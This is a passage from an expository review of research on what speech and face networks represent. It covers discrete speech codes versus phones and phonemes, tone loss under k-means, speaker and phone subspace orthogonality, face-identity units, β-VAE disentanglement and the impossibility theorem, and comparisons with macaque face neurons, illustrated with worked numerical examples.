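Hsu and colleagues use three measures of agreement between codes and phones, including phone purity and cluster purity. Phone purity is the share of frames that would get the right label if every code stood for its most common phone, which here is (8 + 4 + 8)/24 = 0.83. Cluster purity is the share of a phone's frames that have that phone's most common code, averaged over phones, which here is 8/12 = 0.67.

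The third measure comes from information theory. Without the codes, a frame is equally likely to be [b] or [p], which is 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Codes 1 and 3 remove all of it and code 2 removes none. Since code 2 covers a third of the frames, the average uncertainty that remains is 1/3 of a bit. This is the conditional entropy of the phone given the code, H(phone | code). The reduction, 2/3 of a bit, is the mutual information. Hsu and colleagues divide it by the original uncertainty:

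PNMI = 1 − H(phone | code) / H(phone) = 0.67

If a finer clustering splits code 1 into two codes of four frames each, one for [b] before "ee" and one for [b] before "oo", phone purity and PNMI stay the same because they measure how well a code identifies a phone. Cluster purity and the entropy of the code given the phone measure how widely a phone is scattered across codes, so cluster purity falls to 0.5 and the entropy for [b] rises from 0.92 to 1.58 bits. Real data show the same pattern. When Hsu and colleagues went from 100 to 500 clusters of MFCCs, phone purity rose slightly, from 0.335 to 0.356, and cluster purity fell from 0.099 to 0.031. They also warn that phone purity would reach 100 percent if every frame had its own code, so scores are hard to compare between codebooks of different sizes.

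### What the codes correspond to

With 500 clusters each, PNMI was 0.276 for MFCCs, 0.637 for HuBERT's first-round activations and 0.704 for its second-round activations. Training on unlabelled speech therefore brings the codes much closer to phones, but a lookup table from codes to phones would still make many mistakes. A set of 8,976 units from a supervised speech recogniser scored 0.809. Baevski and colleagues found that many of wav2vec 2.0's codes specialise in particular sounds. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (Labrak et al., 2025) reports the same for 250 clusters of WavLM activations.

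In *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022) found that HuBERT's codes match events smaller than a phone. To make a [p], for example, a speaker closes the lips and then releases them. HuBERT tends to represent the closure and the release with different codes, so one phone corresponds to a short sequence of codes.

Abdullah's doctoral thesis, *The Representation of Speech Variability and Variation in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), measured how much the codes vary within each of 40 phone categories in TIMIT. The average entropy was 3.97 bits for an English wav2vec 2.0 and 3.52 bits for a multilingual version. Abdullah pooled the entries of the two codebooks, and every frame uses one entry from each, so even a phone that always had the same pair of entries would score 1 bit. Subtracting that bit leaves the equivalent of about eight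 equally common entries per codebook in the English model and six in the multilingual one. No phone had zero entropy, which Abdullah takes as confirmation that codes and phones do not match one to one. Pooling makes zero entropy impossible, but the conclusion still holds because even the most consistent class, the affricates (the sounds at the start of "chin" and "gin"), averaged 3.33 bits in the English model and 2.86 in the multilingual one. Abdullah left closures out, so the split between closure and release cannot explain the variation.

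The codes scatter more for sounds that vary more. Vowels, which change a lot with stress, accent and neighbouring sounds, averaged 4.28 bits in the English model, while consonants averaged 3.78. The voiced [v] had 4.40 bits and its voiceless partner [f] had 3.41, which Abdullah attributes to differences between speakers in the low-frequency energy of voicing. Similar phones also had similar codes. The distance between two phones' code distributions correlated with the number of phonological features on which they differ, at 0.63 in the English model and 0.61 in the multilingual one.

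In both models, [h] was an exception, grouping with plosives such as [p] and [t] rather than with other fricatives such as [s]. Abdullah attributes this to English plosives often ending in a puff of air that sounds much like [h]. A code for that puff would occur in both "hat" and "pat" and would not identify a phoneme in either.

### Phones in context or phonemes

These results suggest that the codes describe phones in context. A phoneme is the same unit wherever it occurs, so a phonemic code should not change when the neighbouring sounds do. But the argument is not conclusive, because the number of codes could also increase for other reasons, such as differences between speakers. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023), an earlier version of Abdullah's study, acknowledges that it did not control for different sources of variability.

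Researchers also disagree about how to describe the result. Abdullah reports that in 2023 Sicherman and Adi found a strong correspondence between codes and phonemes and attributed the inconsistencies to phonological context. Abdullah thinks Sicherman and Adi mean something different by "phoneme" than Wells and colleagues do.

Allophones, the different phones that count as one phoneme, offer a sharper test of whether learned codes are phonemes. The English "t" has at least four. It is pronounced with a puff of air in "tap", without one in "stop", as a quick tap of the tongue in "butter" (in American English) and as a catch in the throat in "kitten". A phonemic representation should group these together even where grouping by sound alone would give a different result.

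In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) probed speech models using the words "peak", "speak" and "beak". The "p" in "speak" lacks the puff of air heard in "peak", so it sounds more like the "b" in "beak". One probe had to group "speak" with "peak" because they share the phoneme "p", and another had to group it with "beak" because of the similar sound. Since a probe could solve the phonemic task just by detecting the "s", Martin and colleagues added a third class of words, with "s" before a different consonant, and required the probes to separate those too.

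Both probes were almost perfect on HuBERT's full activations, so the activations contain the information for both groupings. Martin and colleagues then reduced the activations to their 16 main dimensions to make the task harder. The phonemic grouping was now easier to read in HuBERT's early layers, but the phonetic one caught up in later layers. The early advantage is weak evidence for phonemes, because a HuBERT trained on sounds other than speech and one with random weights also did better on the phonemic grouping than on the phonetic one, which Martin and colleagues had not expected. All the recordings also came from one speaker, whose "speak" and "beak" may have been less alike than usual. The study probed only HuBERT's continuous activations, not its discrete codes.

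Other evidence comes from pronunciation scoring. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, modelled each phoneme as 32 clusters of activations instead of one and measured how far a speaker's sounds fell from those clusters. The method did better than the alternatives on four of five collections of speech by people with speech disorders or foreign accents. On one of the collections of disordered speech, its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.623, compared with 0.568 for the best single-cluster method. On two other collections the gain was less than 0.01. The method also calculated scores differently, so the extra clusters may not account for all of the improvement.

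Phonemes are also specific to a language, and adults often struggle to distinguish sounds that their own language does not contrast. According to *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), earlier tests found no such effect in HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0. We would expect this if their representations track phones rather than phonemes.

Tone gives the clearest evidence about the codes themselves. In Mandarin and Yorùbá, changing the pitch of a syllable can change the word, so tone is as much a part of the sound system as the difference between "b" and "p". Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, trained classifiers to identify vowels and their tones, first from the activations of HuBERT-type models and then from the same activations after k-means with 500 clusters. The scores run from 0 to 1:

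| | Vowel, activations | Vowel, codes | Tone, activations | Tone, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Yorùbá | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The vowel scores show that a sequence of codes can identify a vowel almost perfectly, even though single codes are ambiguous. But the clustering loses much of the information about tone. Osakuade and King attribute this to tone accounting for much less of the variation in the activations than vowel quality does, so k-means uses its clusters to separate vowels. Increasing the number of clusters from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the Mandarin tone score only from 0.80 to 0.87. A better remedy was to cluster in two steps, with 50 codes for the phones and 450 for what remained after subtracting them, which raised the scores to 0.79 in Mandarin and 0.83 in Yorùbá with only 500 codes. K-means therefore preserves the largest differences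 in the activations, which are not always the ones that distinguish words.

### Sharp boundaries and hidden competitors

Perception experiments provide another test. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes a 1957 study in which Liberman and colleagues varied one acoustic cue in even steps to produce a series of sounds from "ba" to "da". Perception is categorical if listeners switch labels abruptly at some point in the series and tell neighbouring sounds apart better near that point than elsewhere.

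An abrupt switch between codes proves little, because k-means creates boundaries whether or not the data contain any. If sounds are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, k-means with two clusters puts the centres at 2.5 and 7.5 and the boundary at 5, even though the data have no gap there. With five clusters, it would create four such boundaries. A switch is informative only if it falls where listeners hear one sound change to another. The continuous activations provide better evidence, and in the word series in *Sylber*, those of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM showed only a modest sharpening.

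Training on labelled speech can make a model's output much more concentrated on a single label. Ten Bosch, Bentum and Boves (2023), in *Phonemic competition in end-to-end ASR models*, studied a wav2vec 2.0 model that they had trained further on about seven hours of transcribed Dutch. The model outputs a sequence of phone labels, which are unrelated to the codebook entries. The top label usually gets nearly all the probability, and the order of the others can look random. Theories of human listening, by contrast, hold that similar sounds compete, so [t] and [k] are close competitors of [p].

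Ten Bosch and colleagues trained a small nonlinear classifier on each layer and examined the probabilities it gave to the phones it did not choose. In most layers, these probabilities favoured phones of the same broad class as the chosen one, such as other plosives. In the last layer of the further-trained model, they matched the chosen phone's class no better than they matched random sets of phones. Yet the classifier for that layer was the most accurate, at 98 percent, compared with 83 percent for the first of the 24 layers. The vowels also moved apart, and their arrangement changed from one much like a phonetician's vowel chart in the first layer to something closer to a ring in the eighteenth.

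In this respect, the last layer represents phones more like letters, since the letter "b" is no closer to "p" than to "m". But the model had extra training on phone transcripts, so people had supplied the categories. Without this extra training, the runners-up in the last layer still tended to resemble the winner. The classifiers also learned from the further-trained model's own labels, and only from frames to which it had assigned a phone. This probably excluded many of the ambiguous moments when competition would be strongest.

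## Separating who is speaking from what is said

A recording of someone saying "pin" contains information about both the word and the speaker. Speech models trained on unlabelled audio are not explicitly trained to separate the two. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) predicted that they would do so anyway, because any speaker can make any speech sound, and a network that predicts speech efficiently should represent independent sources of variation independently.

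The study tested two kinds of model that predict upcoming frames of a recording from earlier ones. Autoregressive predictive coding (APC) is trained to reproduce the upcoming frame, while contrastive predictive coding (CPC) is trained to pick it out from among wrong frames.

### Averages, directions and angles

Liu and colleagues averaged the frames of each of 40 speakers across all phones, and the frames of each of 39 phones across all speakers. They ran principal component analysis (PCA) on each set of averages. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The leading directions for the speaker averages span the speaker subspace, and those for the phone averages span the phone subspace.

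Take an invented layer with three units, in which a voice simply adds a fixed amount to unit 3:

| | Ann | Ben | Phone average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [a] | (6, 0, 1) | (6, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 3) |
| [s] | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 3) |
| [m] | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Speaker average | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 5) | |

The speaker averages differ only in unit 3, so the speaker subspace is a vertical line in the direction (0, 0, 1). The phone averages differ only in units 1 and 2, so the phone subspace is a horizontal plane at right angles to that line. Deleting the speaker direction, as with a probe's direction, removes the differences between speakers and keeps the distances between phones the same. Both speakers' [a], for example, becomes (6, 0, 0).

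Now suppose that Ben's voice differs from Ann's by (3, 0, 4). The speaker direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the step from [s] to [a]. Removing this direction still makes the two speakers identical, but it also shrinks the distance between [a] and [s] from 6 to 4.8. The closer the two subspaces are to perpendicular, the less removing the speaker direction shrinks the distances between sounds.

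In the larger of two CPC models, the 20 leading speaker directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 with the closest phone direction (an angle of about 83 degrees), and the maximum was 0.26 (about 75 degrees). An average this low is not very remarkable in a layer of 512 units, where a random direction has a similarity of only about 0.11 with the closest of 39 others. But speech activations are not random. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first two speaker and phone directions were very strongly aligned in an untrained CPC network, so training does separate them.

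The speaker and phone directions still overlap somewhat. When Liu and colleagues averaged each combination of speaker and phone separately, ten of the 13 leading directions matched only phone directions, one matched only a speaker direction, and two matched both. Those two distinguished male from female speakers and also carried some phonetic information.

### Removing the speaker

Next, Liu and colleagues deleted all 40 speaker directions and trained new linear probes on what was left. They also used a discrimination test on short sequences such as "aba" and "apa", which counts an error when the activations for one "aba" are closer to those for "apa" than to those for an "aba" from a different speaker. The error rates before and after the deletion were:

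| Model | Speaker probe | Phone probe | Discrimination across speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, large | 0.5% → 82.3% | 25.2% → 25.4% | 4.1% → 3.8% |
| CPC, small | 10.2% → 84.7% | 36.5% → 37.2% | 8.1% → 6.7% |
| APC | 15.5% → 85.5% | 36.3% → 36.8% | 9.8% → 9.2% |

The deletion left information about phones almost intact and made phones slightly easier to match across speakers, which is good evidence that phone and speaker information are separable. However, some speaker information remained. Guessing among 40 speakers would be right 2.5 percent of the time, and the probes were still right about six or seven times as often.

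A subspace computed from the same people it is tested on might only distinguish those people. Liu and colleagues therefore computed another from 251 other speakers and deleted its 57 leading directions from the large CPC model. Speaker error rose to 65.5 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for the subspace computed from the test speakers, while discrimination error fell to 3.8 percent in both cases. The subspace thus transfers only partly to new voices. Subtracting each utterance's average activation hid the speaker slightly better, with an error of 69.0 percent, but reduced discrimination error less. For APC, subtraction did better on both measures.

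### Measuring orthogonality with one number

Cosine similarities treat all pairs of directions alike, even though an overlap between two major directions matters more than one between two minor ones. Mohamed and colleagues devised a measure that accounts for this, cumulative residual variance (CRV). To compute it for phones with respect to speakers, they delete the speaker directions from the phone averages one at a time, starting with the largest. CRV is the area under the curve that plots the share of phone variance remaining after each deletion against the share of speaker variance removed so far. A value of 1 means that deleting the speaker directions removes none of the phone variance.

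In the three-unit example, CRV is 1 when Ben's voice changes only unit 3. When his voice changes the units by (3, 0, 4), deleting the single speaker direction leaves 71 percent of the phone variance, so CRV is 0.71.

Mohamed and colleagues found high CRV in all six trained models they examined, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its final layers, though below the trained models. Phone probes tended to be more accurate on layers with higher CRV, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in five models and 1.0 in CPC. But how evenly the phone averages spread out over the available directions predicted phone accuracy better overall, so orthogonality to the speaker is probably not the main reason that some layers represent phones well.

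All six models were trained on English. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, applied CRV to wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, and tested each model on those four languages and Thai. Phone and speaker subspaces were largely orthogonal in every combination, with no obvious effect of training or test language.

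Tone is harder to separate from speaker identity because pitch conveys both the tone of a syllable and much of the character of a voice. Tone and speaker subspaces were still largely orthogonal, but less so than phone and speaker subspaces, and the advantage over an untrained network was smaller. The separation was clearest in models trained on the tonal language used in the test.

Tones and phones were most orthogonal in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai, which matches how independently they occur in the three languages. Gubian and colleagues measured the link between a syllable's tone and its final consonant on a scale from 0 (completely independent) to 1 (completely dependent), and found values of 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai. The result supports the original hypothesis that networks put independent properties at right angles, though three languages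 are a small sample. Choi and colleagues suggest that the same principle may apply to their subspaces for neighbouring phones.

### Networks trained to recognise words or speakers

Networks that learn from labels may not need to retain information about the speaker's voice. Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, trained the same type of network to recognise either words or speakers. They measured separability in each layer as the largest number of categories, relative to the layer's number of dimensions, for which a linear boundary can still split most random groupings of those categories.

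In the network trained on words, 50 speakers became harder to separate from layer to layer, and ended up less separable than in an untrained network. They became easier to separate only when training included recognising speakers. A network trained on both tasks separated words and speakers, but less well than the networks trained on only one. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that outputs letters, also lost speaker separation in the second half of its layers.

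These results are compatible with those for self-supervised models, which have to predict audio that depends on the speaker's voice, whereas a word recogniser can treat the voice as noise. Liu and colleagues leave open why CPC encodes speakers. The wrong frames in its training task came from the same speaker as the right one, so recognising the voice would not have helped to tell them apart.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) identified speakers from the activations of the speech model wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5 percent accuracy at the best layer. When they instead predicted the activations from properties of the speech, speaker identity contributed less than phonetic or acoustic properties. It dominated the upper layers only after the model was further trained to identify speakers.

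### What the averages leave out

Even when the averages for speakers and phones are at right angles, individual frames or utterances may not separate cleanly into speaker and phone parts. Suppose Ben's voice raises unit 1 for vowels and lowers it for consonants, by amounts that cancel out. Ben's average would not show this, so deleting the speaker subspace would not remove it. A classifier given the phone could still use unit 1 to tell Ben from Ann.

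Experiments on voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, suggest that real voices interact with phones. In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) changed WavLM activations and turned them back into sound with a vocoder. Adding the same vector to every frame, which would be enough if a voice were a fixed offset as in the three-unit example, changed the voice considerably but did not turn it into the target voice. An automatic speaker verifier had an error rate of 7.7 percent when telling the converted speech from the target's real speech, where 50 percent would mean a perfect imitation. Rotating and reflecting the activations, which changes different frames by different amounts, raised the error rate to 27.7 percent, and an unrestricted linear transformation raised it to 31.8 percent.

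The words stayed intelligible throughout. A speech recogniser made errors on 5.0 to 5.5 percent of them, compared with 4.1 percent for the original recordings. A linear operation can change the voice while keeping the words intelligible, though this operation does more than shift the activations. As with the steering of phonological features, only a vocoder used the altered activations, so the test of causal use is incomplete.

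*SSL-GMMVC* (Tanabu, Nishijima and colleagues, 2026) went further and blended several linear transformations, with weights that vary by frame. With 300 training utterances, four transformations raised the verifier's error from 25.7 to 27.4 percent. In a version with two, the choice between them partly followed whether a sound was a sonorant, such as a vowel or nasal. The gain is small, so one transformation captures most of the effect of a voice. But the gain is still weak evidence against methods such as *Eta-WavLM* (2025), which uses a linear equation to estimate the speaker's contribution to the activations and assumes that speaker information is constant throughout an utterance.

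A stricter test of the subspaces themselves comes from Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They computed a 40-dimensional speaker subspace in HuBERT from the averages of 40 speakers, then trained linear probes on 40 other speakers, both inside the subspace and on everything outside it:

| Input to the probe | Speaker accuracy | Phone accuracy |
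|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 79.9% | 87.8% |
| Speaker subspace only | 18.1% | 61.3% |
| Everything else | 54.3% | 87.5% |

As in the earlier studies, removing the subspace barely affects how well phones can be identified. But the subspace contains little of the information that distinguishes the new speakers, much of which lies outside it. It also contains a lot of phonetic information: phones can be identified from it slightly more accurately than from 40 random directions, which gave 57.7 percent accuracy. This is possible even though the main speaker and phone directions are nearly at right angles, because phonetic information is spread widely through the layer.

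LEACE, a more elaborate method that also corrects for correlations between units, found a subspace from which probes identified speakers with 48.9 percent accuracy and phones with only 11.7 percent. Speaker accuracy outside the subspace was still 54.4 percent. When Naowarat and colleagues used 1,172 speakers and enlarged the subspace to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, speaker accuracy outside it fell to 6.9 percent, but phone accuracy inside it rose to about 70 percent. At least in HuBERT, no compact linear subspace seems to hold the identity of speakers in general.

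Training a network specifically to separate speaker from content does not fully separate them either. In *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*, Cox and Barker (2026) trained a small network to split WavLM's activations into a speaker part and a content part, using synthetic speech in which every speaker said every sentence. A keyword classifier reached 93.0 percent accuracy on the content part, but also 84.9 percent on the speaker part. The second score may be high partly because the classifier had only 12 options.

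### Degrees of voice similarity

Even a perfectly separated speaker subspace would represent people by properties of their voices, such as pitch and loudness, rather than by a name for each person. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged WavLM's activations over each utterance and applied PCA. The first direction corresponded mainly to pitch and gender, and the second to loudness and speaking rate. They then moved utterances along each direction and resynthesised them. Moving along the first varied the average pitch from 100 to 300 hertz but changed loudness by only 5 decibels, while moving along the second varied loudness from 40 to 70 decibels.

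These directions are fairly separable, but they are graded, so they fail the test of discreteness. Two people with similar voices will be close together on them, and the same person's position can change because loudness and speaking rate vary from one occasion to the next. A network could still build a discrete identity from these graded directions, as people do when they recognise a friend on the phone, but PCA on averages does not reveal one.

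Pitch belongs partly to the speaker and partly to the content. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026), by the same group, split WavLM's activations into a content part shared by all speakers and a transformation specific to each speaker. The speaker part contained the speaker's average pitch, and the content part contained the rise and fall of pitch within an utterance. Large pitch changes made through the speaker part also changed the apparent gender of the voice, while those made through the content part changed the speaking style.

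## Face identity, gender and age in single units and in whole layers

How a face looks in a photograph depends on who the person is, the angle of the head, the lighting and the expression. A recognition network trains on photographs labelled with people's identities, and its units respond to mixtures of properties that are hard to name. A β-VAE instead learns to redraw unlabelled faces, and some of its units correspond to nameable properties such as age or smiling.

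### Deleting units from a recognition network

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), Parde, Hill and colleagues studied a network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. The activations of the 512 units in its top layer serve as its description of a face. The researchers ran about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people through the network, kept random subsets of these units, and measured how much information remained.

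Their identity score is the probability that two photographs of the same person have more similar activations than two photographs of different people, so 0.5 is chance. They used linear models to predict gender and viewpoint, the horizontal angle of the head. They also calculated the share of the variation in each unit's activation that each factor accounts for.

| | With all 512 units | With fewer units | Average share of one unit's variation |
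|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Score of about 1.0 | 0.95 with 16 units, 0.80 with 4, 0.72 with 2 | 69.1% |
| Gender | 91.1% correct | Steady decline | 0.45% |
| Viewpoint | Error of 7.35 degrees | Chance level at 32 units | 0.20% |

Sixteen units, 3 percent of the layer, are enough to match photographs well, and the choice of units makes little difference. This is because every unit varies with identity and different units provide different information. For 95 percent of pairs of units, the absolute correlation between their activations was below 0.17. If each unit only sorted people into "high" and "low", independently of the others, 12 units would allow 4,096 combinations, more than the number of people in the test.

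The 69 percent figure is somewhat inflated because there were only about six photographs per person. With groups that small, even a random grouping would account for about 16 percent of the variation. But the lowest figure for any unit was 66 percent, so the conclusion that all units carry identity information still holds.

Information about gender and viewpoint is spread much more thinly across units. The responses of about 72 percent of the units differed reliably between men and women, and those of 55 percent differed between viewpoints, but the differences were always small. A linear model must add up many weak signals to predict either one, which is why deleting units hurts these predictions more.

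### Why the units resist a name

The factors are easier to tell apart in the layer as a whole than in single units. When Parde and colleagues applied PCA to the activations, identity information was mostly in the first 150 or so directions, gender in roughly the next 50 (with a second concentration among the first ten), and viewpoint in the directions after 200. Each unit overlapped about equally with directions of all three kinds, so its activation depends on identity, gender and viewpoint at once.

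Training gives the network little reason to do otherwise. To classify a face, the network computes a score for each person as a weighted sum of the top layer's units. Suppose that the layer has two units, a face has the activation (2, 1), and the weights for a certain person are (1, 3). The score is 2 + 3 = 5. Now rotate the layer by replacing the units with two mixtures:

new unit 1 = 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2

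new unit 2 = −0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2

The activation becomes (2, −1). If the weights rotate in the same way, they become (3, 1), and the score is again 6 − 1 = 5. The scores stay the same for every face and person, so the rotated network identifies people equally well. But if the old units encoded gender and viewpoint separately, each new unit depends on both. Nearly all possible rotations mix the factors like this, and a training objective that rewards only identification scores every rotation equally.

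Parde and colleagues warn that a neuroscientist who recorded from these units one at a time would wrongly conclude that most are tuned to identity, because they respond more to some people than to others, and that none are tuned to gender or viewpoint. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found a subset of identity-selective units in a recognition network. Those units also distinguished new faces, and manipulating the network showed that they matter for recognition. The two findings are compatible, since a unit can respond selectively to certain people even if other units also carry identity information.

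Directions in a recognition network's activations can match attributes we can name, even if its single units do not. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the output activations of recognition networks, using about 17 million face images. To name a feature, they used a model that compares images with text to find the images that best and worst fit a description such as "wearing a baseball hat". The description's score was the share of well-fitting images on which the feature is active minus the share of poorly fitting ones. A feature active on 80 percent of the faces with hats and 5 percent of those without would score 0.75. They also checked whether the images that activate the feature most fit the description.

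Todorov and colleagues then added a feature's direction to a face's activation and used a separate network to turn the result into a picture. They report that this can change properties such as a beard or hairstyle with a negligible effect on identity matching. The small effect is partly due to geometry, because adding a step of length 0.5 at right angles to an activation of length 1 leaves a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original. As in the vocoder experiments on speech, the edits do not show whether the recognition network uses hats or beards to identify people.

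### A network that redraws faces

A β-VAE (beta-variational autoencoder) learns by compressing pictures and then redrawing them. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, trained such networks on 2,100 photographs of faces. An encoder converts each photograph into a mean μ and a noise level σ for each of 50 units. The network draws a random value for each unit from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, and a decoder turns the 50 values back into a picture. Training maximizes

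E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the photograph and z is the list of unit values. The first term is an average over the random draws, and it is higher the better the decoder's picture matches the original. In the second term, q(z | x) stands for the bell curves that the encoder chose for this photograph, and p(z) for fixed, mutually independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen curves are from the fixed ones. Each unit contributes

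½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every photograph has no penalty but carries no information. A unit with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 has a penalty of 2.25. If β is 1, using the unit is worthwhile when it improves the first term by more than 2.25. If β is 4, the improvement has to exceed 9. Raising β therefore makes the network use fewer units and store less detail, which makes the pictures blurrier.

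Raising β also pushes the units towards independence. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) split the average KL penalty into two parts. The first is how much information the units carry about the photograph, and the second is the distance between the overall distribution of unit values and the fixed bell curves, which are independent of each other. A network that puts age partly in unit 3 and partly in unit 7 makes those units correlated, and a high β penalizes the correlation. However, even when the units are independent, a single unit can still mix several attributes.

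### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can be sure of finding the true factors behind unlabelled data unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data. The simplest case has two factors, such as head angle z₁ and smile z₂, which vary independently across faces and each follow the standard bell curve. On a graph of one against the other, the faces form a round cloud. Now describe the same faces with a rotated pair, using the same numbers as before:

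u₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

u₂ = −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

The variances of u₁ and u₂ are both 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which makes them independent because z₁ and z₂ follow bell curves. The rotated cloud therefore has the same round shape as the original, and a decoder that reverses the rotation before drawing would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. Turning the head changes only z₁ in the first description but changes both u₁ and u₂ in the second. A method that uses only the pictures cannot determine which description is right, however many pictures it gets.

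This argument works only if the cloud is round. If both factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cloud would be a square, and rotating it would visibly tilt it. The full proof handles such cases by stretching each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, rotating, and then undoing the stretch. The result is an upright, evenly filled square in which each coordinate depends on both original factors. The proof works for two or more independent factors.

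Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data and networks have structure that could favour the right description. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, identified a built-in assumption that helps β-VAEs. The encoder adds independent noise to each unit. Designers chose this for convenience, but it means that rotating the units can increase the training loss.

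Suppose that changing the head angle by one unit changes the picture by 10, and changing the smile by one unit changes it by 1. The KL term depends mainly on the product of the two noise levels σ, which we fix at 0.01. If each unit encodes one factor, the network can keep the head-angle unit precise (σ² = 0.001) and let the smile unit be noisy (σ² = 0.1). The average squared error in the picture is then 100 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the units are the mixtures u₁ and u₂, noise in either one disturbs the head angle, and the smallest possible error is 0.97. In this example, the overall penalty for mixing grows in proportion to β, which is a second reason raising β pushes factors into separate units.

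If both factors changed the picture equally, training would penalise mixtures no more than separate units. The mechanism therefore favours directions that affect the picture by different amounts, much as PCA does. These directions need not be properties that people have words for. β-VAEs can succeed without contradicting the theorem because this mechanism is one of the assumptions the theorem requires of a method.

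Locatello and colleagues also tested how reliable such methods are by training more than 12,000 models with six related methods on seven sets of simple images, such as geometric shapes and toy cars. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. They found no dependable way to recognise the good models without labels. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

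Higgins and colleagues addressed the selection problem by comparing models with one another. They trained 400 β-VAEs, with 40 values of β from 0.5 to 20 and ten random starting points for each. They kept the 51 whose units best matched the units of other models with the same β. This requires no labels, but it assumes that models that separate the factors well will find roughly the same factors, while the others will each find different ones.

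For networks that are trained on labels, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that, under idealized conditions, the best network with enough units encodes the factors relevant to its labels linearly, but each unit may encode an arbitrary mixture of them. This fits what Parde and colleagues found. Guaranteeing one factor per unit requires further conditions, including factors that are never negative and usually small, exactly as many units as factors, units that cannot go below zero, and a preference for small activations.

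These conditions rule out mixtures because some rotations would require negative values, which the units cannot have, and others would produce larger activations. For example, if z₁ and z₂ follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of z₁² is 2, while the average square of the mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which has the same variance, is 3. In simulations, units aligned much less well with factors when the factors could be negative. Head angle is such a factor, since it can go left or right of centre, so the theorem offers limited support for expecting units in face networks to represent one factor each.

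### Comparing model units with face neurons

Higgins and colleagues used the β-VAE to test whether single neurons in the brain encode separate factors. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which two macaques viewed the 2,100 photographs, each shown three to five times for 150 milliseconds. Electrodes recorded 159 neurons in AM, a region of the inferotemporal cortex that responds to faces. The researchers trained the β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs.

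To measure the match, Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron's firing from all the model's units, using a form of linear regression that favours small and zero weights. They then measured how concentrated the weights were. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total weight that go to each of D units, a neuron's alignment is

1 + Σ p log_D p

If the model has four units, a neuron scores 1 if it depends on only one of them, 0.5 if it depends equally on two, and 0 if it depends equally on all four. The model's overall score is an average that counts neurons with larger weights more heavily. A neuron that the model cannot predict at all has no effect on this average, so the score measures how neatly units match neurons but not how much of the brain's activity they explain.

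The β-VAE had a higher alignment score than every baseline:

- an ordinary autoencoder and an ordinary VAE (β = 1) with the same architecture
- a classifier with the same encoder, trained to tell the 2,100 faces apart
- VGG-Face, a recognition network trained on almost a million images of 2,622 people
- PCA and a related method, independent component analysis
- the active appearance model, which researchers build by hand from 80 landmarks on each face

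Higgins and colleagues also used random subsets of the neurons in place of model units, and the β-VAE scored about as high as those subsets. Across the 400 β-VAEs, the measure of disentanglement had a correlation of 0.96 with alignment.

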